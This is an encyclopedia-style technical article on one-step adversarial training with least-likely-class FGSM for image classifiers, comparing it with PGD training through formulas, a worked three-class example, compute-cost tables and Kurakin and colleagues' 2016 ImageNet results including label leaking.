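# Least-likely-class FGSM in one-step adversarial training, compared with multi-step training

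## Adversarial training, one-step attacks and multi-step attacks

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, most often image classifiers, harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image slightly to push the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Finding a damaging alteration usually takes several gradient calculations per image, which makes the method slow. One-step adversarial training saves time by using a single gradient, usually through the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). One variant, least-likely-class FGSM, uses that gradient to push the image towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. Since 2016, researchers have reported conflicting results on whether one-step training protects a network against multi-step attacks.

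### Adversarial examples and the ball around an image

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda and fed it to an image classifier called GoogLeNet. They shifted each pixel up or down by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

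Researchers studying such alterations limit their size, usually for images with the l-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this limit as a budget that lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a set amount. That amount is the radius, epsilon (ε), and the set of all images within it is the l-infinity ball around the original. The ball is a cube whose corners are the images in which every pixel has changed by the full ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 permits a change of up to eight brightness levels. This is the usual radius on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

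Real attackers do not keep to such a limit and can rotate an object, cover part of it or change the lighting. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but defend the ball as a well-defined test. They argue that a network that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although passing the test does not guarantee robustness under those conditions.

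### Threat model and attack

In computer security, a threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues use the term in this sense, but work on image classifiers often uses it for the capabilities alone. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the threat model as the feasible set, which contains every valid image within distance ε of the original. An attack is a procedure that searches this set for a harmful image.

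By these definitions, least-likely-class FGSM is an attack. It takes an image and returns one point in the ball. The ball is the threat model, and it stays the same whichever attack searches it. Some papers confuse the two terms. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines the threat model as the ball but, a few lines later, uses the least-likely-class formula to "produce the threat model". *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) lists two attacks under the heading "Threat models". The distinction matters because a network may correctly classify the one point that FGSM returns and still fail at many other points in the ball. Robustness to the attack is therefore a much weaker property than robustness to the threat model.

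### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct class and δ is the perturbation, the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation in the ball around one image that raises the loss most, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimum is the training problem of finding the weights that make the average of those worst losses as small as possible.

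If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no attack, known or future, can fool the network on that image with a perturbation in the ball. Computing the maximum exactly is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, and is infeasible for a large network. Training therefore uses an attack to approximate it. At each training step, the algorithm runs the attack against the current network on a batch of images, computes the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

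Mądry and colleagues justified this substitution with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a valid direction for reducing the outer objective. The theorem does not strictly apply, because the loss of a typical network is not differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The justification is weaker for attacks that use little computation. The weaker the search, the less one can infer from a low training loss about the rest of the ball.

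### FGSM: one step

FGSM solves the inner problem exactly for a simplified loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so that g_i measures how fast the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. Close to the original image, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each pixel has its own term in the sum, and the limit of ε applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is to raise the pixel by the full ε; where it is negative, to lower it by ε. Together these choices give

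$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

and they raise the linear approximation by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The size of an individual gradient entry plays no part in the choice: a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. The sum also explains why invisible changes can do so much. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the effect on a linear model grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays the same. An image with many thousands of pixels gives the attacker many thousands of small contributions that all push the same way.

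For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation within the allowed radius. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with a radius of 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Deep networks are not linear, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion state that FGSM is still guaranteed to find the worst perturbation only if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. Otherwise, the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. FGSM's perturbation is as long as the limit permits, because it always moves to a corner of the ball. At small radii, the loss is often close enough to linear that the error doesn't matter much. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that even ordinary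 networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which gives some reason for caution.

### PGD: many steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. It starts from the original image or, more often, from a random point in the ball, and repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

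where α is the step size. The clipping is the projection: any pixel that has moved by more than ε goes back to the limit. PGD-K means PGD with K steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two brightness levels each at a radius of eight levels, enough to travel from the centre of the ball to any corner and still change course on the way. Where the loss surface curves, PGD can follow it, whereas FGSM commits itself to the direction that looked best at the start.

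To see how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places in the ball but at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is the main argument for using PGD training as the standard for judging faster methods. PGD training is slow because each step needs its own gradient. According to Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, PGD training with N steps typically takes N times as long as ordinary training.

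### The attacker's target and the attacker's access

Both FGSM and PGD, as given above, are untargeted: they raise the loss on the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack lowers the loss on a chosen wrong class, so the plus sign in front of the step becomes a minus. The least-likely class was first used as a target in a multi-step attack. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has a thousand classes, some of them nearly alike, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) used the least-likely class to force cruder mistakes, such as labeling a dog an airplane.

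Targeting the least-likely class has a drawback in training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) note in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a single step towards this class addresses the inner maximum of the min-max problem only indirectly. That maximum is the greatest loss on the correct class, and the perturbation that best promotes one particular wrong class may not produce it.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and computes gradients on the network itself. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network, and it often fools the target as well. White-box attacks are normally stronger, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives this as the reason most robustness tests use them. The CIFAR-10 network of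 Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 50.0% of test images under white-box PGD-7, and 64.2% under PGD-7 perturbations transferred from an independently trained copy. If a white-box attack does less damage than a transferred one, its search has failed, because an attacker with the weights could always run the transferred attack too.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given radius, and the figure means little unless both are stated. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Under white-box attacks at a radius of 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. Carlini and Wagner stress that such scores are only upper bounds on a network's true robustness, because a stronger attack may find harmful perturbations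 that a weaker one missed.

The radius matters just as much. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a radius of 0.7, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could recognise. The 70% reflected the weakness of FGSM, the only attack in that evaluation. Beyond image classifiers, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) also warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models.

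One-step training is especially prone to misleadingly high robustness scores, and later work has named several ways this happens. Label leaking, a term from Kurakin and colleagues, means that the network uses the pattern of the perturbation to identify the correct label. Gradient masking means that the network's gradients stop pointing to harmful perturbations that still exist. Catastrophic overfitting, named by Wong and colleagues, is a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during one-step training. *SORA* (2026) describes this loss as happening within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under the one-step attack jumps.

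Even PGD can overstate robustness. Croce and Hein traced this partly to its fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD then has no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune:

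- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the network's outputs, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

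An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On ImageNet, the targets are the most likely wrong classes, the reverse of the least-likely-class rule. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so nine targets cover every wrong class.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 network scored 89.48% under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and zero under the second.

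Recent comparisons of one-step methods therefore report AutoAttack alongside PGD. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained over twenty methods under identical conditions, including ELLE, which adds a penalty to keep the loss locally linear. Over three CIFAR-10 runs, ELLE averaged 47.19% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. That spread would fit two runs near 47% and one failed run near 3%, in which case the failed run's accuracy under PGD-50 would have been about 37%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for its one-step networks. AutoAttack's FAB and Square Attack components found no adversarial examples that its two PGD variants had missed, which is consistent with the absence of gradient masking.

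## How the least-likely-class perturbation is computed and what it costs

Least-likely-class FGSM with a random start computes a new perturbation for every training image at every update. This takes two gradients, one of the loss on the least-likely class to compute the perturbation and one of the ordinary training loss to update the weights. Wang and Zhang (2018) describe all the parts of this procedure in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, although they preferred a different target class for their own networks.

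### The algorithm

Take an image x with correct class y, and a radius ε. One update runs as follows.

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel, with every value equally likely. These numbers form the noise u, and x + u is a random point in the ball.
2. Run the network on x and find the class with the lowest probability, y_LL.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image, with y_LL in place of the correct class: g = ∇L(θ, x + u, y_LL).
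4. Step against the sign of that gradient: δ = u − ε · sign(g).
5. Clip δ so that no pixel changes by more than ε, then clip x + δ so that every pixel keeps a valid brightness.
6. Adjust the weights to lower L(θ, x + δ, y), the loss on the altered image with its true label.

The minus sign in step 4, which every targeted attack needs, is easy to get wrong, and Lin and colleagues print their formula with a plus. A plus sign would push the image away from the class to which the network already assigns the lowest probability.

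Step 5 keeps each pixel both within the allowed radius of its original value and within the valid brightness range. With a radius of eight brightness levels, a pixel with brightness 3 may end anywhere from 0 to 11, because brightness cannot be negative.

Step 6 uses the true label, not the least-likely class. If the attack perturbs a picture of a dog towards "airplane", the network still trains on the label "dog". Training on y_LL would teach the network to predict the class that the attack targets.

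### Where the target came from

The least-likely class was first used to produce more striking errors on ImageNet, since a well-trained network usually gives its lowest probability to a class that looks nothing like the image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* called untargeted attacks sufficient for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because both have only a few quite different-looking classes.

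That first version took many steps, each changing pixel values by one brightness level. Even at fairly small radii, it made the network misclassify most of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A single untargeted step roughly halved the network's accuracy at the smallest radii, and larger radii reduced it little further until the noise began to ruin the images.

Kurakin and colleagues then cut the attack to one step and used it for training. Another reason they liked the least-likely class as a target is that the formula never uses the true label, so the perturbation should not reveal it. They also described a variant that picks the target class at random.

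The original reason has little force on CIFAR-10, where most later experiments on one-step training took place.

### Target, gradient and step size

Papers that combine a random start with a single step differ in which image they use to choose the target, where they take the gradient, and how large a step they use.

| Method | Start | Target chosen on | Gradient taken at | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
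| Step-LL, Kurakin and colleagues | none | clean image | clean image | ε |
| R+Step-LL, Tramèr and colleagues | α up or down per pixel, at random | clean image | noisy image | ε − α |
| Least-likely variant in Wang and Zhang | uniform in the ball | clean image, true class excluded | noisy image | ε |
| Lin and colleagues | uniform in the ball | clean image | clean image | ε |
| Untargeted FGSM, Wong and colleagues | uniform in the ball | no target | noisy image | 1.25ε |

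The effect of the noise depends on where the gradient is taken. If the loss surface bends sharply close to the image, the gradient at a noisy point may give a direction that the gradient at the image itself does not. Lin and colleagues' version takes the gradient at the clean image, so the noise cannot change the direction of the step, only how far each pixel moves.

The step size determines how far the pixels end up from their original values. Suppose the gradient pushes a pixel upwards regardless of the noise. With uniform noise and a step of ε, the pixel reaches the upper limit if its noise was positive, which happens half the time. Otherwise it stops between its original value and the limit. The average change is 0.75ε, so if the loss is linear, the perturbation changes it on average by three quarters as much as a step of ε from the clean image would. With a step of 1.25ε, 62.5% of pixels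 reach the limit and the average change rises to about 0.86ε. With a step of 2ε, every pixel reaches the limit whatever its noise, so the random start affects the result only through the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues split the radius ε in half. Each pixel first moves up or down by ε/2 at random, then by another ε/2 in the direction of the step. The pixel ends at the limit if both moves are in the same direction and returns to its original value otherwise, so their perturbations contain only the values −ε, 0 and ε.

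### What the target does to the direction

The difference between a targeted and an untargeted step follows from the formula for the loss. The network's last layer gives each class k a score z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all classes. The cross-entropy loss on a class c is −log p_c, which works out as

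$$L(c) = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now take the gradient with respect to the pixels. The first term gives −∇z_c. The second gives the average of all the logit gradients, each weighted by the probability of its class. If m stands for this weighted mean, then

$$\nabla L(c) = m - \nabla z_c, \qquad m = \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

Croce and Hein use the same expression with the terms for the correct class collected. An untargeted attack follows this gradient for the correct class y, and a least-likely-class attack goes against it for the class y_LL. The two directions, before the attack takes their signs, are

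$$d_{\text{untargeted}} = m - \nabla z_y = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y)$$

$$d_{\text{LL}} = \nabla z_{LL} - m$$

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) describes the gradient with respect to the logits as the prediction minus the target in both cases.

The untargeted direction moves the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. The most confusing class, meaning the wrong class with the highest probability, therefore has the most influence, and the least-likely class has very little. This suits an attacker because the most confusing class needs the smallest increase in probability to overtake the correct one.

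The targeted direction reverses these roles. The least-likely class gets a weight of 1 − p_LL, which is close to 1, and every other class k gets −p_k. The step therefore lowers the score of the correct class, but also that of the wrong class most likely to be confused with it. If "cat" and "dog" are nearly tied as the top classes, a step towards "airplane" lowers both scores, and whether the network makes a mistake depends on which falls more.

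The targeted step does have one numerical advantage on images whose untargeted gradient rounds to zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that the exponential for a wrong class rounds to zero once its logit is about 17 below the highest in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 103 below in 32-bit. The least-likely-class direction remains nonzero in these cases because its weights approach +1 for the target and −1 for the correct class. It approaches zero only when the target's probability nears 1, and by then the attack has succeeded.

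With only two classes, the distinction disappears for correctly classified images. The least-likely class is then the one wrong class w, and the formulas reduce to

$$d_{\text{untargeted}} = p_w\,(\nabla z_w - \nabla z_y), \qquad d_{\text{LL}} = p_y\,(\nabla z_w - \nabla z_y)$$

These vectors differ only in length, and taking the sign discards the length, so both attacks return the same perturbation if they start from the same point. A two-class experiment therefore cannot show whether the target matters, except through the images that the network misclassifies.

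The two-class rule fails for those images because the least-likely class is the true class. d_LL becomes ∇z_y − m, the opposite of the untargeted direction, so the step moves the prediction towards the correct class.

The same thing happens with any number of classes whenever the network ranks the true class last. An untrained network ranks the classes roughly arbitrarily, so at the start of training this should affect about one image in ten on CIFAR-10 and one in a thousand on ImageNet. It becomes rarer as the network learns. Wang and Zhang avoid the problem by choosing the target only from the wrong classes. The definitions given by Kurakin and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues do not exclude the true class.

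### A worked example with three classes

Consider a classifier that sees images of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with brightness from 0 to 1. Its three logits are linear:

- z_A = 4x₁ + 2x₂
- z_B = 2x₁ + 3x₂
- z_C = −2x₁ − x₂

The image is (0.5, 0.5), its true class is A and the perturbation radius is 0.2. The logits for A, B and C are 3, 2.5 and −1.5, which give probabilities of 61.8%, 37.5% and 0.7%. The network classifies the image correctly, with a logit margin of 0.5 over B, the most confusing class. C is the least likely class.

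Because the logits are linear, the gradient of each one is simply its pair of coefficients. The untargeted direction gives A a weight of −0.382, B a weight of +0.375 and C a weight of +0.007:

$$d_{\text{untargeted}} = -0.382\,(4,2) + 0.375\,(2,3) + 0.007\,(-2,-1) \approx (-0.79,\ 0.35)$$

FGSM therefore darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, each by 0.2. The least-likely-class direction gives A a weight of −0.618, B −0.375 and C +0.993:

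$$d_{\text{LL}} = -0.618\,(4,2) - 0.375\,(2,3) + 0.993\,(-2,-1) \approx (-5.21,\ -3.35)$$

Step-LL therefore darkens both pixels. The table gives the results, along with those for Step-LL with its sign reversed and for a least-likely-class step from a random start.

| Perturbation | Change to (x₁, x₂) | Margin of A over B | Loss on A | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.7% |
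| Untargeted FGSM | (−0.20, +0.20) | −0.1 | 0.75 | 1.0% |
| Step-LL | (−0.20, −0.20) | 0.3 | 0.59 | 3.7% |
| Step-LL, sign reversed | (+0.20, +0.20) | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.1% |
| Random start, then least-likely-class step | (−0.20, −0.08) | 0.18 | 0.63 | 2.5% |

Only FGSM makes the network misclassify the image. The margin equals 2x₁ − x₂, and FGSM minimises it over the ball by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. Step-LL darkens both pixels. Darkening the second raises C's score relative to both A's and B's, but it also lowers B's score relative to A's, which increases the margin. C's probability rises more than fivefold but is still far too low for the network to predict C.

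A least-likely-class step with the wrong sign makes the image easier to classify than the original, so the network would train on images it already classifies by a wider margin.

Suppose the random start adds noise of (−0.06, +0.12). The gradient at the noisy image still points toward darkening both pixels, so the step takes the perturbation to (−0.26, −0.08), and clipping brings the first value back to the radius, −0.20. The resulting margin of 0.18 is lower than Step-LL's 0.3, but only because the noise happened to brighten the pixel that the attacker should brighten. Noise of (+0.06, −0.12) would have led to (−0.14, −0.20) after clipping, with a margin of 0.42. The average margin over all draws is 0.35, slightly worse for the attacker than Step-LL without noise. Since a random start weakens the average step on a linear classifier, any benefit it has in training a deep network must come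 from the curvature of the loss or from the greater variety of the perturbations.

Targeting B instead would have produced the same signs as FGSM, and so the same misclassification. Wang and Zhang targeted the most confusing class for a similar reason, and they also found in measurements on CIFAR-10 that the least-likely-class step was the much weaker attack.

### Counting the passes

A forward pass computes the logits from the pixels, and a backward pass computes the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights or the pixels. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per update, while one-step adversarial training needs two, one to compute the perturbation and one to update the weights.

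Training with K-step PGD (PGD-K) takes K + 1 forward-backward passes per weight update, one for each attack step and one to update the weights. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate that each attack step takes about as much computation as the pass that updates the weights. PGD-7 training therefore takes eight passes per update, four times the two that a one-step method takes.

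Some published comparisons count only the compute used by the attack. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes a PGD-10 attack as taking ten times as much compute as its own untargeted one-step attack. Including the weight update, the ratio is 11 to 2, or 5.5. Training that alters only part of each batch takes even less compute. Kurakin and colleagues altered 16 of the 32 images in each batch, which halved the attack computation per update.

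A least-likely-class method may also need an extra forward pass to find its target, depending on which images it uses. If the target and the gradient both come from the clean image, as in Step-LL and the method of Lin and colleagues, one forward pass is enough, because the program can find the least likely class from its output and then run the backward pass from that class. The same holds if both come from the noisy image. But if the target comes from the clean image and the gradient from the noisy one, as in Wang and Zhang's method, the program must first run a separate forward pass on the clean image. Untargeted FGSM never needs this extra pass, because the label comes with the data.

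Measuring the compute used by the extra pass requires a finer unit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measures compute in forward passes. A backward pass that computes the weight gradients takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so an ordinary update takes three units. A backward pass that computes only the image gradient takes about one unit, so each attack step takes two.

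| Training method | Forward-backward passes | Cost in forward passes | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Untargeted one-step | 2 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Least-likely-class, target and gradient from the same image | 2 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Least-likely-class, target from the clean image, gradient from the noisy one | 2, plus 1 forward | 6 | 2.0 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 17 | 5.7 |
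| PGD-10 | 11 | 23 | 7.7 |

By this count, a separate pass to choose the target increases the compute for one-step training by a fifth. The increase is modest, but it doesn't make the gradient more accurate, and a program can avoid it by choosing the target on the noisy image. PGD-7 still takes almost three times as much compute as one-step training with the extra pass.

The training times reported by Shafahi and colleagues fall between the predictions of the two counts. Counting whole passes predicts that PGD-2 takes 3 times as long as ordinary training and PGD-7 takes 8 times as long, while the finer count predicts 2.3 and 5.7. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and PGD-7 took 5,418, which is 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, PGD-2 took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and PGD-7 took 6.4 times as long. The finer count assumes that the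 program skips the weight gradients during the attack, so a program that computes and discards them loses that saving.

These ratios matter most on large datasets. According to Shafahi and colleagues, two earlier projects that trained ImageNet classifiers on targeted multi-step attacks used 53 and 128 GPUs. Their "free" training method computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. Their CIFAR-10 runs took between 785 and 816 minutes, only slightly longer than ordinary training.

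Free training computes the gradients for the attack and the weight update in a single backward pass. This works because both use the loss on the correct class, y, which the attack raises and the update lowers. Least-likely-class training cannot do this directly, because its attack uses the loss on the least likely class, y_LL, while the weight update uses the loss on y. The two could share a forward pass, but each needs its own backward pass.

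Single-step training is also used outside image classification because it takes little computation. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies untargeted FGSM with a random start to world models, networks that predict the results of actions. This takes twice as many backward passes as ordinary training, compared with three times as many for PGD-2 and four times for PGD-3, and the extra steps did not consistently improve results in the paper's tests. For image classifiers, Wong and colleagues likewise treat one epoch of random-start FGSM training as equal in computation to two ordinary epochs, though total training time also depends on how many epochs a method needs.

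## ImageNet, 2016: a network trained on least-likely-class steps

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, using Step-LL as the training attack, and presented the work in 2017 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their network resisted one-step attacks almost completely, but multi-step attacks defeated it nearly as easily as an undefended network.

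### The training set-up

The network was Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015. Fifty machines trained it together, each on a batch of 32 images, so every weight update used 1,600 images. Training took about 150,000 updates, or nearly 190 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The first 10,000 updates used only clean images. Delaying adversarial training in this way made little difference to the results and let many experiments start from the same partly trained network.

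After the delay, Step-LL examples replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch. The attack had no random start. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to mix clean and altered images in each batch, because Inception v3 uses batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals according to averages over the current batch. Their loss gave the altered images less weight than the clean ones:

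$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \lambda \sum_{\text{altered}} L\right)$$

Here m is the batch size, 32, k is the number of altered images, and λ is their weight, 0.3. With k = 16, the altered images are half of the batch and account for 23% of the total weight (4.8 of 20.8).

Altering 16 of the 32 images in each batch was a compromise between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. In a separate comparison, a network trained with four altered images per batch scored 78.3% on clean images and 65.8% under Step-LL at a radius of 16/255. With 16 altered images, the scores were 77.6% and 75.4%. Altering all 32 lowered clean accuracy to 76.3% and raised accuracy under attack by less than half a percentage point.

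### Why a fixed radius failed

Kurakin and colleagues reported that a network trained at one fixed radius became robust only at that radius. They therefore drew a new radius for each image from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale, taking absolute values and truncating the distribution at 16. About 70% of the radii were below 8, and the average was just under 6. The upper limit matches the one in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, which treats changes of up to 16 levels as either unnoticeable or faint noise.

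A fixed radius fails because the attack always produces a full-size perturbation, so the training loss depends on the network's outputs at the clean image and at the end of the step, but not in between. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, observed the consequence on CIFAR-10, using untargeted one-step training with a random start. They checked 100 points along the attack direction for each image. When the network lost its robustness to PGD-7, it also began to misclassify some images under smaller perturbations in that direction, while still classifying the same images correctly with no perturbation and with the full-size one.

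Kim and colleagues blamed the fixed size of the step rather than its direction. Their remedy is to test several points along the step and train on the one nearest the original image that the network misclassifies. Training with random radii also exposes the network to intermediate points, but does not search for those it misclassifies. On ImageNet, this training produced roughly equal accuracy under Step-LL at every radius tested, but did not make the network robust to multi-step attacks.

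### One-step success and multi-step failure

The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for which the network's first choice is correct. The clean scores differ slightly between attacks because Kurakin and colleagues tested the multi-step attacks on networks from slightly earlier in training.

| Attack | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
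| Step-LL | ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Step-LL | Step-LL | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely | ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely | Step-LL | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative untargeted | ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative untargeted | Step-LL | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

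The method worked very well against the attack used in training. At 16/255, accuracy under that attack rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. A deeper version of the network reached 74.4% under attack and lost 0.6 points on clean images.

The trained network's accuracy under Step-LL rises from 73.5% at 2/255 to 74.5% at 8/255. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one. Step-LL must therefore have missed harmful perturbations within the allowed radius at 8/255.

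The iterative attacks found many adversarial examples for the trained network. They start from the clean image and change each pixel by one brightness level per step, taking two or three steps when the perturbation limit is 2/255 and 20 when it is 16/255. At 2/255, the iterative attack towards the least likely class lowered the trained network's accuracy to 29.1%, compared with 73.5% under a single step. With 20 steps at 16/255, its accuracy was 1.5%, and the undefended network's was 0.7%.

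Under the untargeted iterative attack, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one at every radius. The attack was weak, leaving even the undefended network with 25.9% accuracy at 16/255, so the trained network's 23.2% is not a sign of remaining robustness. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, later ran untargeted PGD for up to 1,000 steps on another undefended ImageNet network and reduced its accuracy to roughly zero at the same radius.

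Changing the network helped only a little. Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of filters in each layer from half to twice the usual. With twice as many filters, accuracy under one-step attacks nearly matched clean accuracy, but accuracy under iterative attacks stayed well below it at every size. They also replaced the activation function, the nonlinear operation applied after each layer. The best replacement raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely attack from 30.2% to 47.0% at 2/255, but no version scored above 2.4% at 16/255.

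### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on untargeted FGSM examples. Altering images with FGSM at 16/255 raised this network's accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 87.0%.

Their explanation is that FGSM adds information about the correct class to the image. The perturbation is the sign of the loss gradient for that class, so its pattern depends on the class. The transformation is also simple and predictable because it uses one gradient from a known starting point. During training, the network can lower its loss by learning which pattern goes with which class, without becoming better at recognising the object in the altered image. An FGSM test on labelled images also uses the correct label, so the same shortcut works there and inflates the score.

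Kurakin and colleagues count an image's label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the image after a perturbation computed with the true label but misclassifies it after one computed without that label. By this definition, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in an MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014. Nobody had noticed, because at most perturbation radii the attack still caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

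He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the mechanism directly on CIFAR-10. They took networks that had undergone catastrophic overfitting in untargeted one-step training, gave each image a random label and ran FGSM with that label. This should push a normal network's prediction away from the random label, so the two should match less often than the 10% expected by chance. But the network trained at 16/255 predicted the random label for more than 90% of images, and the one trained at 8/255 did so for about 40%, because they were classifying the perturbation much more than the image.

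In the 8/255 network, much of this ability depended on one of the 64 channels, or feature maps, that the first layer produces. When He and colleagues removed that channel, accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points.

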